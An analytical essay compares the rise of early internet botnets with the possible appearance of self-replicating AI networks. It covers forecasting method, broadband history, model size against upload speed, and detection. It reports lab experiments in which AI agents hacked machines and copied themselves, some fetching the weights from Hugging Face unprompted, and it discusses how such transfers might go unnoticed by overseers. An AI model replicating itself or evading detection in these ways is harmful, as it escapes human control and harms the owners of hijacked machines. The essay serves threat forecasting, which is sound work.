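# Early Internet Botnets as a Guide to When Self-Spreading AI Networks Might Appear

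## Botnets, AI models that copy themselves, and the comparison between them

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers. Criminals have run botnets for more than two decades, largely on home computers, to send spam or knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Some forecasters and security researchers now expect AI models to spread in a similar way, by setting up copies of themselves on one hijacked machine after another, but they disagree about when. The history of botnets might help estimate the date. Self-copying programs existed long before large botnets, which appeared at roughly the time that homes got broadband, and self-spreading AI networks might take a similar length of time to develop.

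### Worms, bots and botnets

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. A bot is a program that carries out tasks on a computer for someone elsewhere, though people often use the word for the computer too. Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan (2012), engineers at the Internet provider Comcast, define a botnet as "a concerted network of bots capable of acting on instructions generated remotely" in *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks*. They note that most infections hit the personal computers of ordinary users.

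Bots traditionally get their instructions by contacting a command server. Early bots took orders over Internet Relay Chat, an old system of chat rooms, and anyone who found the server and switched it off disabled the botnet. Later designs let bots pass instructions to one another, so there was no single machine to seize.

Worms and botnets overlap, but either can exist without the other. The Morris worm of 1988 infected about a tenth of the Internet within a day, and nobody commanded the machines afterwards. The Emotet botnet had infected 1.6 million systems by the time police took it down in January 2021. It grew through emails that it sent from its victims' own accounts to their contacts, so each new infection needed a person to fall for the message. Both cases appear in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), an essay by Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped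 the WannaCry worm in 2017. The difference matters for forecasting because a worm can finish spreading within a day, while a botnet has to keep gaining machines faster than owners and Internet providers clean them, switch them off or disconnect them.

A trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, that usually takes up gigabytes. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and engineers measure its speed in tokens, or word pieces, per second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model, and its developer cannot recall it.

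A model by itself only produces output. To act on computers, it needs software, often called a harness, that feeds it information and carries out the commands it writes. The model and harness together make an AI system. An AI replicator is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other machines without a person's help. The payload is whatever must reach a new machine before that machine can join the network. The old worms' payload was a small program, while an AI replicator's may include the model's weights.

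### Three things called an AI botnet

People use the phrase "AI botnet" for at least three arrangements, and the broadband comparison bears on them very unequally.

One case is an AI-written botnet, an ordinary botnet whose author had a model's help with the code. The model plays no part after the code is finished, and the hijacked machines run only software that a 2005 botnet could have run. The botnet can spread over home internet connections because its payload is as small as those of earlier botnets. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine the equivalent case for worms: how much damage would follow if AI helped more people build worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017.

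In a provider-directed botnet, a model running in a company's data centre decides what the hijacked machines do. Exchanging text with the model uses little of a modern connection's bandwidth. But the network depends on the provider's servers, much as older botnets depended on a command server, and the provider can refuse requests or close the account. Whether this counts as an AI replicator depends partly on how the term is defined, because the harness spreads to new machines while the model stays in the data centre.

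In a self-hosted botnet, the hijacked machines run the model themselves. The clearest case so far is a laboratory worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). On an isolated test network, the worm ran an open-weight model on captured machines with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models), and weaker captured machines sent their queries to those. No AI provider can cut off a network like this, but gigabytes of weights have to reach at least some of the machines. Copies sent between homes must go out over the sender's uplink, the upload side of a connection, which is usually slower than the download side. The receiving machine then needs enough memory and processing power to run the model. The limits of home connections matter fully only for self-hosted botnets, and they matter less in the Guan design because most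 machines in the network don't need their own copy of the model.

People can easily lose track of which arrangement is under discussion. *adaptive agentic worms are here*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the Guan experiment. One commenter argued that the worm had not truly replicated because a central computer had supplied the model. When the post's author objected, the commenter checked, found that the weights had been copied to captured GPU machines, and concluded that the remaining gaps were "probably rather easy to close".

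The terms *AI swarm* and *botnet* are also used for two related but separate subjects. *AI swarm* can mean coordinated fake accounts on social media, as in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, which also applies the word "botnet" to hand-run Twitter accounts. Ars Technica's *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools* (2026) describes botnets that attackers could assemble by inserting malicious commands into material that people's AI tools read. Attackers would gain access through the AI tool, but the resulting network need not run a model.

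### Forecasting from past cases

Using early botnets to estimate when self-spreading AI networks might appear is an example of forecasting from similar past cases, a method with its own literature. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, traces the method to a textbook project in Israel in the 1970s. After about a year of work, Kahneman asked each member of the team to write down how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Fox had known this when he guessed about two years along with everyone else, and the book ended up taking eight years.

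The team's guesses came from the inside view, which means reasoning from the details of the case, such as the chapters already written. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, in which the forecaster sets those details aside and looks at what happened in a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to forecast from. Those outcomes give a baseline prediction, which the forecaster then adjusts for known differences in the current case. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and "neglect the statistics of the past".

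The evidence is good for familiar tasks. *inside outside view*, a reference page on LessWrong, cites a study of students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished earlier essays. Planners of large building projects also have records they can use. *The outside view*, a chapter on forecasting, reports that planners typically overestimate demand for new railways by 51 percent, and someone planning the next line can apply that figure directly.

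There is no such database for self-spreading AI. Home broadband arrived only once, so a forecast based on it uses a reference class with one member, and other people can choose a different class. In a dispute recorded on LessWrong, the economist Robin Hanson holds that forecasts about the far future should start from a class of similar cases. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side finds its own class obvious and neither can persuade the other. The history of botnets likewise supports more than one forecast. The broadband years suggest that many years pass between something becoming possible and becoming common, but the events of 2017 suggest the wait can be short. Halstead and Righetti recount that powerful hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency leaked in April of that year, and that WannaCry and NotPetya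 had both used them within two months.

Kahneman's team was also forecasting when a single team would finish, whereas the first AI replicator in the wild (on real networks, without the owners' consent) would appear when the fastest of many groups succeeds. If, purely for illustration, 50 groups try independently and each has a 2 percent chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. So the usual lesson of the outside view, that projects take longer than their planners think, applies only weakly to a first appearance. It applies better to the date of a large and lasting network, which has to survive many setbacks after the first success.

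Most published dates for an AI worm come from the inside view. In *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (March 2026), the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber reasoned from current incidents, chiefly one in which an attacker tampered with a coding tool so that it installed an AI agent on about 4,000 users' machines before anyone noticed. The LessWrong commenter who had misremembered the Guan experiment gave such worms a 20 percent chance of appearing by the end of 2026 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2027, based on the experiment and how fast small open-weight models are improving. Neither forecast uses the time botnets took to appear.

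### What people take from the history of worms

Writers who do look back at the old worms mostly use them for purposes other than forecasting when self-spreading AI networks might appear. Hutchins uses them to dispute security vendors' claims that AI now lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm of 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million computers without using AI. Hutchins adds that language models are slow by comparison, and that most criminals have little interest in them because they can buy what they need as a cheap, finished service.

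This is a persuasive answer to the vendors. It is less informative about self-hosted networks, because every worm on Hutchins's list carried fixed code and none had to deliver a model. The remark about criminals may matter more for the comparison than the speed records do. If attackers ignore a workable technique because their current methods are already profitable, a long delay can result from lack of motive, and faster home connections would not end it.

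Halstead and Righetti draw a different conclusion from the same history. They note that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then put such attacks beyond most people's ability, and states have carried out the major ones since. They infer that many people would be willing to release a worm but lack the skill, especially the skill to find flaws that let a worm spread without any action by the user. If AI supplied that skill, they argue, many would use it. They also ran a small survey of security experts and practised forecasters, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. Respondents broadly agreed that skill was the bottleneck but disagreed about how willing states would be. The hackers of 1998 to 2005 are also an uncertain guide to how willing people would be today, because people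 now have other ways to make money from an intrusion.

The alarmed reading of the comparison appears in LessWrong comments on *the agentic clusterfuck*, a post about open-weight agents that earn enough to pay for their own computing. One commenter predicts outbreaks like those of 2001. The commenter notes that the 2001 worms relied on flaws for which a patch already existed, and expects new worms to rely on flaws that nobody has patched yet, because users now patch more reliably. Another comment calls an AI worm "basically bound to happen", because it has worked in a laboratory and "only has to succeed once" outside.

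### The argument from the broadband years

The claim that home broadband held botnets back, and that something similar is holding AI replicators back now, has no canonical statement. Reconstructed as premises, it runs like this:

1. Botnets were possible for years before anyone had a large one.
2. They became large when many homes had fast connections that were always on, and because of those connections.
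3. AI replicators are possible now.
4. They are waiting for a similar change in the home: computers that can run a capable model, and connections that can deliver one.
5. The length of the earlier wait is therefore a guide to the length of the coming one.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises alone. On this account, the delay before botnets appeared lasted as long as households took to buy broadband. The delay before self-spreading AI networks would last as long as households take to acquire computers that can run a capable model, and there is no reason to expect the two to take the same time. Someone who accepts the premise about home hardware would do better to count suitable machines and measure upload speeds than to reuse a number of years from the 1990s, though the history would still help them choose what to measure.

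That premise also applies only to self-hosted networks, not to the AI-written or provider-directed kinds. Even a self-hosted network might run mainly on company and university servers, which have better GPUs and faster uplinks, and use home devices only as peripheral nodes.

"Possible" also means different things for botnets and AI replicators. The Morris worm ran on the live Internet of 1988, on machines whose administrators had no warning, while the Guan worm ran on a closed network where the experimenters had planted weaknesses. If the wait begins at the first success on real networks, it may have started later than June 2026 for AI replicators, or may not have started yet.

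The argument depends most on the premise that broadband caused botnets to grow large. Home broadband spread in the same years that far more people came online, many of them using the same few operating systems, and that spam became a business. Any of these changes could have made botnets large. The Morris worm spread without home connections, so broadband was not what made spreading possible. It more likely contributed a supply of machines that stayed on and connected with nobody watching them.

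## How home computers joined the first botnets, 1988 to 2005

The record partly supports the idea that broadband made botnets large. If it did, attackers should have had few machines while homes used dial-up, and should have turned to home computers as faster connections arrived. Most hijacked machines were in universities and laboratories until 2000, and home computers then joined them in large numbers. But attackers began hijacking home computers when only about one in twenty American adults had broadband, and several other things changed in the same few years.

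### Universities and laboratories, 1988 to 2000

Hardly any homes were on the Internet when the Morris worm spread through it in November 1988. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centres. That was about a tenth of the Internet, which GAO put at over 60,000 computers, though both numbers are rough. University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days. Viruses had already infected personal computers, but GAO described the worm as the first such program to spread by itself over networks. It needed machines that were permanently online and ran similar software, and in 1988 those were in universities and laboratories.

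Bots got their name from Internet Relay Chat in the 1990s, where a bot was a program that took part in a chat room alongside people. Users generally ran these bots on accounts at a university or an Internet provider, because a home computer on dial-up left the network whenever its owner hung up. Most bots were harmless, but rival groups used software to fight over chat rooms. Trinoo, an early tool for flooding a target from many computers at once, came out of these feuds. Mixter, who had written a competing tool, said in a 1999 post to a security mailing list (*Re*) that Trinoo came from groups that wanted to attack other chat users and the chat servers.

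The people who built the first flooding networks in 1999 chose their machines carefully. Houle and Weaver (2001), in *Trends in Denial of Service Attack Technology*, describe intruders testing each candidate by hand and keeping the ones with plenty of bandwidth. Both worked at the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of attacks. On 17 August 1999 a trinoo network flooded a computer at the University of Minnesota and made it unusable for more than two days. Dittrich (1999), in *The DoS Project's "trinoo" distributed denial of service attack tool*, counted at least 227 machines in the attack. Universities had plenty of bandwidth, and 114 of these machines were at sites on Internet2, a fast network for American universities and research institutions. Microsoft's *Distributed Denial of Service Attacks* gives a total of over 1,000 machines used at different times, which is compatible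 with Dittrich's minimum.

The best-known attacks of the period followed in February 2000, when a Montreal teenager known as Mafiaboy flooded eleven companies' sites, including Yahoo, eBay and Amazon. Canadian police told IT World Canada that he had broken into 75 computers on 52 networks, 48 of them at universities. One target, the retailer Buy.com, reported 800 megabits of traffic per second, eight times what its site could handle. A dial-up modem could send at most about 33.6 kilobits per second, so a flood of that size from homes would have needed about 24,000 modems online at once. But the Washington Times (2000) reported that the FBI had identified three computers that served as go-betweens in the attacks, and one of them did belong to a home business, near Portland, Oregon. The other two were at Stanford and the University of California at Santa Barbara.

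### Cable bots

According to Houle and Weaver, attackers shifted from Unix, the usual system on university machines, to Windows in November 2000, when they began actively using several flooding programs written for Windows. Within months, much of the flood traffic came from home computers. On 4 May 2001 a flood knocked the website of a small software company, Gibson Research, off the Internet for 17 hours. Gibson logged the traffic and traced it to 474 Windows PCs, as he describes in *The Strange Tale of the Attacks Against GRC.COM*. About a third of the PCs (155) were connected through @Home and Road Runner, the two largest American cable-Internet providers, and 20 through AOL, the biggest dial-up provider.

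The attackers wanted cable customers in particular. Gibson monitored the chat rooms where they met and saw them ask how many of someone's bots were "cable". Barbara (2001), in *RE*, a mailing-list post by someone who worked with the security team of the chat network DALnet, likewise described attackers who infected mostly badly configured machines on cable lines and kept hundreds of them on private chat servers. Broadband was still unusual in American homes. Survey figures in *Home Broadband 2013* (Zickuhr and Smith, 2013) show that 6 percent of American adults had broadband at home in April 2001 and 41 percent had dial-up, so broadband made up about one home connection in eight. Some of Gibson's 474 machines were abroad, which makes the comparison loose, but two cable companies alone supplied far more of the machines than an attacker would have collected from them by infecting computers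 indiscriminately.

Home botnets seem to have been possible before broadband became common. *Broadband Adoption in the United States* (Horrigan, 2005) reports that about 5 million Americans had broadband at home in June 2000. An attacker who wanted a few thousand home machines could have found them then, even though only 3 percent of adults had a fast line. Attackers seem to have lacked good attack software for Windows and a convenient way to manage large numbers of unreliable machines.

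Chat servers solved the problem of managing many hijacked computers. Houle and Weaver explain that in the 1999 networks, the discovery of one hijacked machine often led investigators to the computer that controlled it, and from there to the whole network. Attackers put a lot of effort into building these networks but used them less than one might expect. Once bots took their orders through a chat server, losing one hardly mattered, so attackers could collect home computers in bulk. These computers were also easy to find, because consumer Internet providers' address blocks were well known. Houle and Weaver cautiously add that Windows home users had a reputation for being less careful about security than professional administrators, and that it was true enough to help explain the attackers' success.

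### Code Red

The Code Red worm spread on 19 July 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. Microsoft had published a patch 23 days earlier. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours. They monitored a large, almost empty block of Internet addresses, where nearly every connection attempt came from a machine searching blindly for others. At its peak, the worm infected over 2,000 new machines a minute.

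Moore and colleagues could link about a fifth of the machines infected with Code Red to home or small-business lines. They sorted the machines by the names that Internet providers give to connections, which often contain a word such as "dialup" or "dsl". In the first week of August, 12.0 percent of the active machines were on broadband and 9.0 percent on dial-up, while identifiable web servers made up 0.5 percent. Another 54.8 percent had no name, and 23.1 percent had names that fitted no category. Home and small-business lines were therefore most of what the researchers could identify, which supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that Code Red "primarily preyed upon home and small business users".

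The times when infected machines were active also suggest that many were in offices, and office machines may well have outnumbered home ones. The number of active machines rose sharply at around 8 a.m. local time, fell through the afternoon and evening, and dipped a little at weekends. Moore and colleagues suspected that these were desktop computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

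The split between broadband and dial-up is a better test of the broadband premise. Code Red was active on four broadband machines for every three on dial-up. In American homes, dial-up users outnumbered broadband users by about seven to one in April 2001, and by between three and four to one in March 2002. If similar ratios held wherever the worm spread, a broadband line was roughly five to nine times as likely as a dial-up line to have an active infected computer.

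Part of that gap comes from how the researchers counted. They averaged the machines active in each two-hour period, so an infected computer that dialled in for an hour each evening was missing from most of the counts. The worm also spread in countries with more broadband than the United States. And people who had Microsoft's web server on a home computer were probably keener users than most, who tended to buy broadband early. The ratio is good evidence that broadband homes were over-represented among the machines an attacker could reach at any moment, but poor evidence that the connection itself was the cause. The worm did not depend on broadband, since the same data show more than 14,000 dial-up machines active in an average two-hour period.

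### What a fast line changed

Providers had offered cable modems widely since 1995 and DSL, broadband over telephone wires, since 1997, but most of the growth in American homes came after 2000. Horrigan's figures rise from 5 million people in June 2000 to 66 million in May 2005. The surveys that Zickuhr and Smith compiled show broadband overtaking dial-up in the last of those years:

| Survey | Adults with dial-up at home | Adults with broadband at home | Total |
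|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | 34% | 3% | 37% |
| April 2001 | 41% | 6% | 47% |
| March 2002 | 38% | 11% | 49% |
| March 2003 | 37% | 16% | 53% |
| April 2004 | 30% | 24% | 54% |
| March 2005 | 28% | 33% | 61% |

Outbreaks in these years were often larger than Code Red. Halstead and Righetti list Sobig, which infected more than a million systems in 2003 and sent spam from them. In 2004, MyDoom infected about 500,000 systems and turned them into a botnet for flooding websites, and Sasser infected between 500,000 and a million. These totals do not separate homes from offices. The belief that home PCs made up most of the botnets of 2002 to 2005 rests on less direct evidence. This includes the targeting of cable customers in 2001 and the Comcast engineers' later observation that most infections hit ordinary users' computers.

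A broadband line was faster than dial-up, stayed connected, and often kept the same address for longer. Speed mattered most for attacks on large targets. Gibson's company had a connection of about 3 megabits per second, which 474 machines could fill by sending 6.5 kilobits per second each. Dial-up modems could have sent that much, but an attacker would have needed tens of thousands of them to disrupt a site the size of Buy.com.

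A constant connection was probably worth more to an attacker than a fast one. If a dial-up computer was online for two hours a day, an attacker who wanted 1,000 machines available at any moment would have had to infect about 12,000. If the machines were always online, 1,000 would have been enough. When a computer was left running unattended, there was also nobody to notice that it had slowed down.

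A stable address seems to have mattered least. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw Code Red coming from about two million addresses, yet only 143,000 were active in the busiest ten minutes. Much of the difference arose because Internet providers kept giving new addresses to the same computers, which stayed infected. Changing addresses were a nuisance for the 1999 networks, whose controlling computers kept lists of the machines they commanded, but a bot that contacted a chat server could connect from a new address every day.

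### Rival explanations

The spread of broadband seems to explain the rise of home botnets better than growth in the number of people online does, at least for these years. The share of American adults with any home connection rose by about two thirds between 2000 and 2005, while the share with broadband rose elevenfold. The main rush onto the Internet had come earlier and had produced no large home botnets by 2000.

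Slow home connections did not keep malicious programs from spreading widely. The ILOVEYOU email worm of May 2000 reached about 50 million systems by Halstead and Righetti's figures, when about 3 percent of American adults had home broadband. It was not a worm in the strict sense, because it relied on people opening an attachment, and it did not create a botnet.

How many computers ran the same software explains the size of outbreaks better than their internet connections do. Ramen and Lion, two worms that attacked computers running Linux and other Unix-type systems, appeared in January and March 2001. Moore and colleagues describe their spread as limited. Code Red infected 359,000 machines that July, and home broadband cannot have changed much in four months. The obvious difference is that a very large number of Windows machines had the flaw Code Red used, and many of their users had no idea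 the vulnerable program was running. Windows also did not turn on a firewall by default until 2004. A common flaw was not enough if the worm was badly written. An earlier version of Code Red used the same flaw a week before but did little damage, because a programming mistake slowed its spread.

Slow patching left those machines open to infection. After the July outbreak, Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of the infected computers every day. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5 percent a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. After it returned that day, the patched share rose from 32 to 64 percent.

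The first home botnets appeared before spam became a motive for building them. Mafiaboy's lawyer described the attacks as a challenge among hackers, and the attacker who wrote to Gibson claimed to be 13 and found the whole thing "very fun". Trinoo grew out of quarrels in chat rooms. None of these people seems to have made money from the machines they controlled. Spam may better explain the growth that followed, since Sobig was designed to send it, and broadband was also spreading by then.

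Comparing countries might separate the effect of broadband from that of other causes, and data on Code Red infections allow a rough comparison. South Korea, which led the world in home broadband, had 10.6 percent of the infected machines, second to the United States with 43.9 percent. That is about 800 infected machines per million people in South Korea and 550 in the United States. Britain, where home broadband had barely started, had about 200 per million. Across these three countries, infection rates were higher where home broadband was more common.

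Patching rates put the three countries in the same order, though. By 14 August, owners had patched 66 percent of the infected machines in Britain, 60 percent in the United States and only 20 percent in South Korea. These figures describe what people did after the outbreak, but if their habits were similar before it, patching explains the differences between the three countries as well as broadband does. Canada is a better test because it was generally ranked second to South Korea for home broadband but had a patching rate close to the American one. It had only about 400 infected machines per million people, fewer than the United States. One country is weak evidence, and Code Red infected many offices, where home broadband made no difference. Still, the comparison shows no clear effect of broadband alone on the number of infections.

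Trends after 2005 suggest that broadband was not the main driver of worms. Home broadband kept spreading, reaching 55 percent of adults in 2008, while major worm outbreaks became rare as security improved. According to Halstead and Righetti, the share of Windows XP users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 percent when Microsoft made automatic patching the default in 2004. Large botnets persisted, and from 2008 the Conficker worm assembled one of about 10 million machines. Worms and botnets may have depended on different conditions, since a worm needs many machines with the same flaw at the same time, while a botnet needs machines that stay useful for months.

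Given that distinction, broadband mattered, but less than the premise assumes. It made a compromised home computer worth keeping, and in 2001 it influenced which homes attackers targeted. The evidence does not show that botnets would have stayed small without broadband, because poor patching, widespread use of the same software, and better control through chat servers could have produced much of the growth on their own.

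### Institutions first, homes later

The order in which attackers took over machines is more useful for thinking about AI than the broadband dates. In 1999 they wanted bandwidth, so they targeted the universities that had it, even though universities had staff who could find and remove intruders. They added home computers once some home lines were good enough and the tools for taking them over in large numbers had become easy to use. The flood that hit Gibson's company came only 21 months after the one at the University of Minnesota.

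Attackers could also keep control of home computers more easily, because their owners tended to patch them more slowly. By 14 August 2001, owners had patched 81 percent of the Code Red machines with .edu addresses, used mainly by American universities, but only 51 percent of those with .net addresses, which many consumer internet providers used. Some institutions were also slow to patch. Of the machines the researchers tried to test at Taiwanese universities, 60 percent were still vulnerable and only 2 percent were confirmed as patched.

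A self-hosted AI network needs machines that can run the model, and these are scarce, so an attacker who behaved like those of 1999 would start with the GPU servers of companies and universities. Guan's team built a laboratory worm that also depended on captured GPU machines. A forecaster who waits for ordinary households to buy suitable computers may therefore be watching the wrong machines. Even a network of home computers could appear before suitable ones are common. Attackers were collecting cable bots in 2001, when 6 percent of adults had broadband, and a few thousand suitable homes were enough.

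The second step, from institutions to homes, may take much longer for AI than it did for flooding tools. Once someone had written a bot for Windows, nearly any home PC could run it, and a better connection just made the PC more valuable. Most home computers can't run a capable model at a useful speed. GPU servers are also expensive and often busy, so their owners have more reason to notice a stranger's program than a university department had to notice some extra traffic in 1999. An AI network could start on institutional machines, as the early flooding networks did, and not spread to homes.

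## The size of what is copied and the speed of the home connection

The worms and bots of the early 2000s were tiny files that a dial-up modem could send in seconds. A self-hosted AI network has to deliver gigabytes of weights to at least some of its machines. Home upload speeds have risen more than a thousandfold since dial-up, and although the payload has grown by far more, most American homes probably now have fast enough connections. One home can usually send another a small but capable model in under an hour, and a model can also reach a machine without using another home's uplink.

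### A worm that fitted in one packet

Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, is the best example of a worm whose speed depended on bandwidth. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software and infected at least 75,000 machines, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Hutchins cites the 8.5-second figure, which comes from the same researchers' preliminary analysis, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003).

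Code Red and Slammer both tried Internet addresses at random. Code Red had to contact each address and wait for a reply before it could send itself, and since most addresses never replied, an infected machine spent most of its time waiting. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted, with its addressing information, in a single 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send the whole worm to each address without waiting for a reply. Only the speed of the machine's connection limited how fast it could send packets. Moore and colleagues estimate that each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 packets a second in the early phase, and the fastest machine they observed sent 26,000.

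An infected machine sending 4,000 of Slammer's 404-byte packets a second used about 13 megabits per second. A dial-up modem could have sent only about ten packets a second, so Slammer's speed depended on well-connected machines. Most of the bandwidth went into searching blindly for victims. Each infected machine found roughly seven new victims a minute at first, or one for about every 34,000 packets (14 megabytes) it sent.

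Fast searching also made less common software a practical target. Attackers had seen little point in releasing a worm against software that ran on fewer than about 20,000 machines, because a random search would rarely find one of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour.

### Kilobytes then, gigabytes now

An AI model is too big to send to random addresses in the hope that one of them is vulnerable. The attacker has to gain access to a machine before sending the weights. The transfer time depends on the file size and the sender's upload speed.

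Code Red was about 4 kilobytes, and Nimda, another worm of 2001, was about 60. A dial-up modem at 33.6 kilobits per second would have sent a somewhat larger bot of 100 kilobytes in 24 seconds. An AI model with 26 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, is far larger. Compressing it to 4 bits per parameter, which reduces its quality somewhat, gives a file of 13 gigabytes. The same modem would have needed 36 days of uninterrupted connection to send that file, or more than a year at two hours a day.

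Home upload speeds vary widely. OpenVault's *Upstream Ascending* (2026) reports that the upload speed providers set for American cable homes averaged 47.3 megabits per second in the second quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier. Real transfers can be slower. SpeedOf.Me (2026) measured a median upload speed of 38.5 megabits per second in the United States in the first half of the year, though its tests include some connections outside homes. Fibre is much faster, with an average provider-set speed of 556 megabits per second in OpenVault's *1Q26 data shows 87.4% delta as fiber upstream average tops 100 GB* (2026). Home broadband delivered by radio from a mobile network is slower, with a median of 18.1 megabits per second for the best American carrier in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026).

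The table shows how long each of these lines would take to send the 13-gigabyte model and a 119-gigabyte one, the largest that researchers copied in a recent replication experiment.

| Connection | Upload speed | 13 GB model | 119 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial-up modem | 33.6 kbit/s | 36 days | 11 months |
| US home broadband by radio, best carrier | 18.1 Mbit/s | 96 minutes | 15 hours |
| US median, all connections | 38.5 Mbit/s | 45 minutes | 7 hours |
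| US cable, average set speed | 47.3 Mbit/s | 37 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| US fibre, average set speed | 556 Mbit/s | 3 minutes | 29 minutes |

British homes fall in a similar range. Ookla (2026) measured median upload speeds of between 19 and 70 megabits per second for six large providers, so uploading the smaller model would take between 25 and 92 minutes.

Today's home uplink is much slower relative to its payload than dial-up was. The 13-gigabyte model is 130,000 times the size of the bot, while the median American uplink is only about 1,150 times as fast as the modem. The model therefore takes 45 minutes to upload, more than 110 times as long as the 24 seconds the modem needed to send the bot. To send the model in 24 seconds, a home would need an uplink of about 4.4 gigabits per second. Cable uplinks would reach that speed in about sixteen years if they kept getting a third faster every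 year.

Copying time did not limit how fast the early worms spread, so the 45 minutes needed to send a model is a poor basis for a forecast. A modem could send Code Red in about a second, but the worm took 37 minutes to double because infected machines spent so long searching for others to infect. Sending a model would take about as long as Code Red took to double, and Code Red still spread around the world within a day. An AI network would also need time to find machines and break into them, so it would grow more slowly than its uplinks allow, but the uplinks alone would not keep it small.

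It matters more that a copy arrives well before someone cleans the sending machine or switches it off. A 36-day transfer would often have been too slow, but a 45-minute one will usually be fast enough, since owners have tended to leave infected computers alone for days or weeks. Once transfers are that short, faster uplinks help less and less. But a larger model of 119 gigabytes might take two or three days to send from a home computer that is on for a few hours each evening.

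In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the research group Palisade told AI agents to break into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up a working copy of a model there. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, but most of these runs simulated both machines on one server, so the 119 gigabytes never crossed the Internet. In a separate test between real locations, a model with 27 billion parameters, close in size to the example above, copied itself through a chain of rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, including breaking in and starting each new copy. These were data-centre machines with powerful GPUs, so the test shows that a model can be delivered over long distances in about an hour, but not that homes could receive and run it.

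### Weights from somewhere else

The sender's upload speed matters only if the weights come from the sender. Open-weight models can also be downloaded from public sites such as Hugging Face. In most successful runs of the Palisade experiment, the agents copied the weights directly, but in a smaller number they found the model on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there, which Air and colleagues had not suggested.

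Home connections usually download much faster than they upload. SpeedOf.Me measured a median American download speed of 143.5 megabits per second, at which the 13-gigabyte model would arrive in 12 minutes and the 119-gigabyte one in under two hours. Each new machine would also download its own copy, so none would have to wait for a single home's uplink. But the network would then depend on a site that its operator does not control. The site could remove the file or refuse requests, though other copies of a popular model would remain elsewhere.

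Some people already keep an open-weight model on their home computer for their own use. An intruder would then need to deliver only the harness and its instructions. Such homes are probably a small minority, but they are also the most likely to have hardware that can run a model well. The Guan worm also demonstrated that not every machine needs the weights.

The comparison with dial-up is therefore strongest for a network that copies a large model from home to home, which is only one way to build a self-hosted network. Anyone relying on slow home uplinks to delay AI replicators would have to explain why the replicators would not build their networks in other ways.

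### Whether anyone would notice

Another objection to large payloads is that they attract attention. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Live Science's article on the Palisade experiment, security experts argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence adds that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that the most powerful models currently need too many resources to replicate themselves.

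A transfer of hundreds of gigabytes would stand out on an ordinary office network, where nobody has a reason to move a file that large between desktop computers. It would stand out less on the machines an attacker would most want. Air and colleagues accept that defenders could in principle detect the transfers and the unusual GPU activity, but note that companies with GPU servers move large models around all the time. They also cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant in which organisations took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. At an hour per copy, a network could grow a great deal in that time. Only the larger models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a 13-gigabyte model is smaller than many video games.

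On a home connection, sending a model would stand out more than receiving one. The average American cable home downloads 653 gigabytes a month, by OpenVault's figures, so downloading a 13-gigabyte model would add about 2 percent. The same home uploads only 58 gigabytes a month, or about 2 gigabytes a day. Sending one copy would add nearly a week's worth of normal uploads in less than an hour, and a computer that sent one copy every day would raise the home's monthly uploads almost eightfold.

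The householder might well not notice even that. *Broadband Usage 1Q 2026* (2026), a post on the industry blog POTs and PANs, predicts that the average household would be surprised by how much it uploads each month and would wonder what the data was. This is one consultant's opinion rather than a survey result, but few people check their upload totals.

Internet providers are better placed to notice large uploads. OpenVault compiles its figures from the traffic of millions of subscribers, so many providers already measure how much data each home sends. The Comcast engineers' recommendations on bots likewise assume that a provider can identify infected customers and warn them. But the amount of data does not show what was sent, and cloud backups and security cameras also produce large uploads. Average uploads on cable lines grew by 19 percent in the year to mid-2026, so heavy uploading is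 becoming less unusual. Nobody watches most homes as closely as a company watches its own network, but a provider with a reason to investigate would have upload data to examine.

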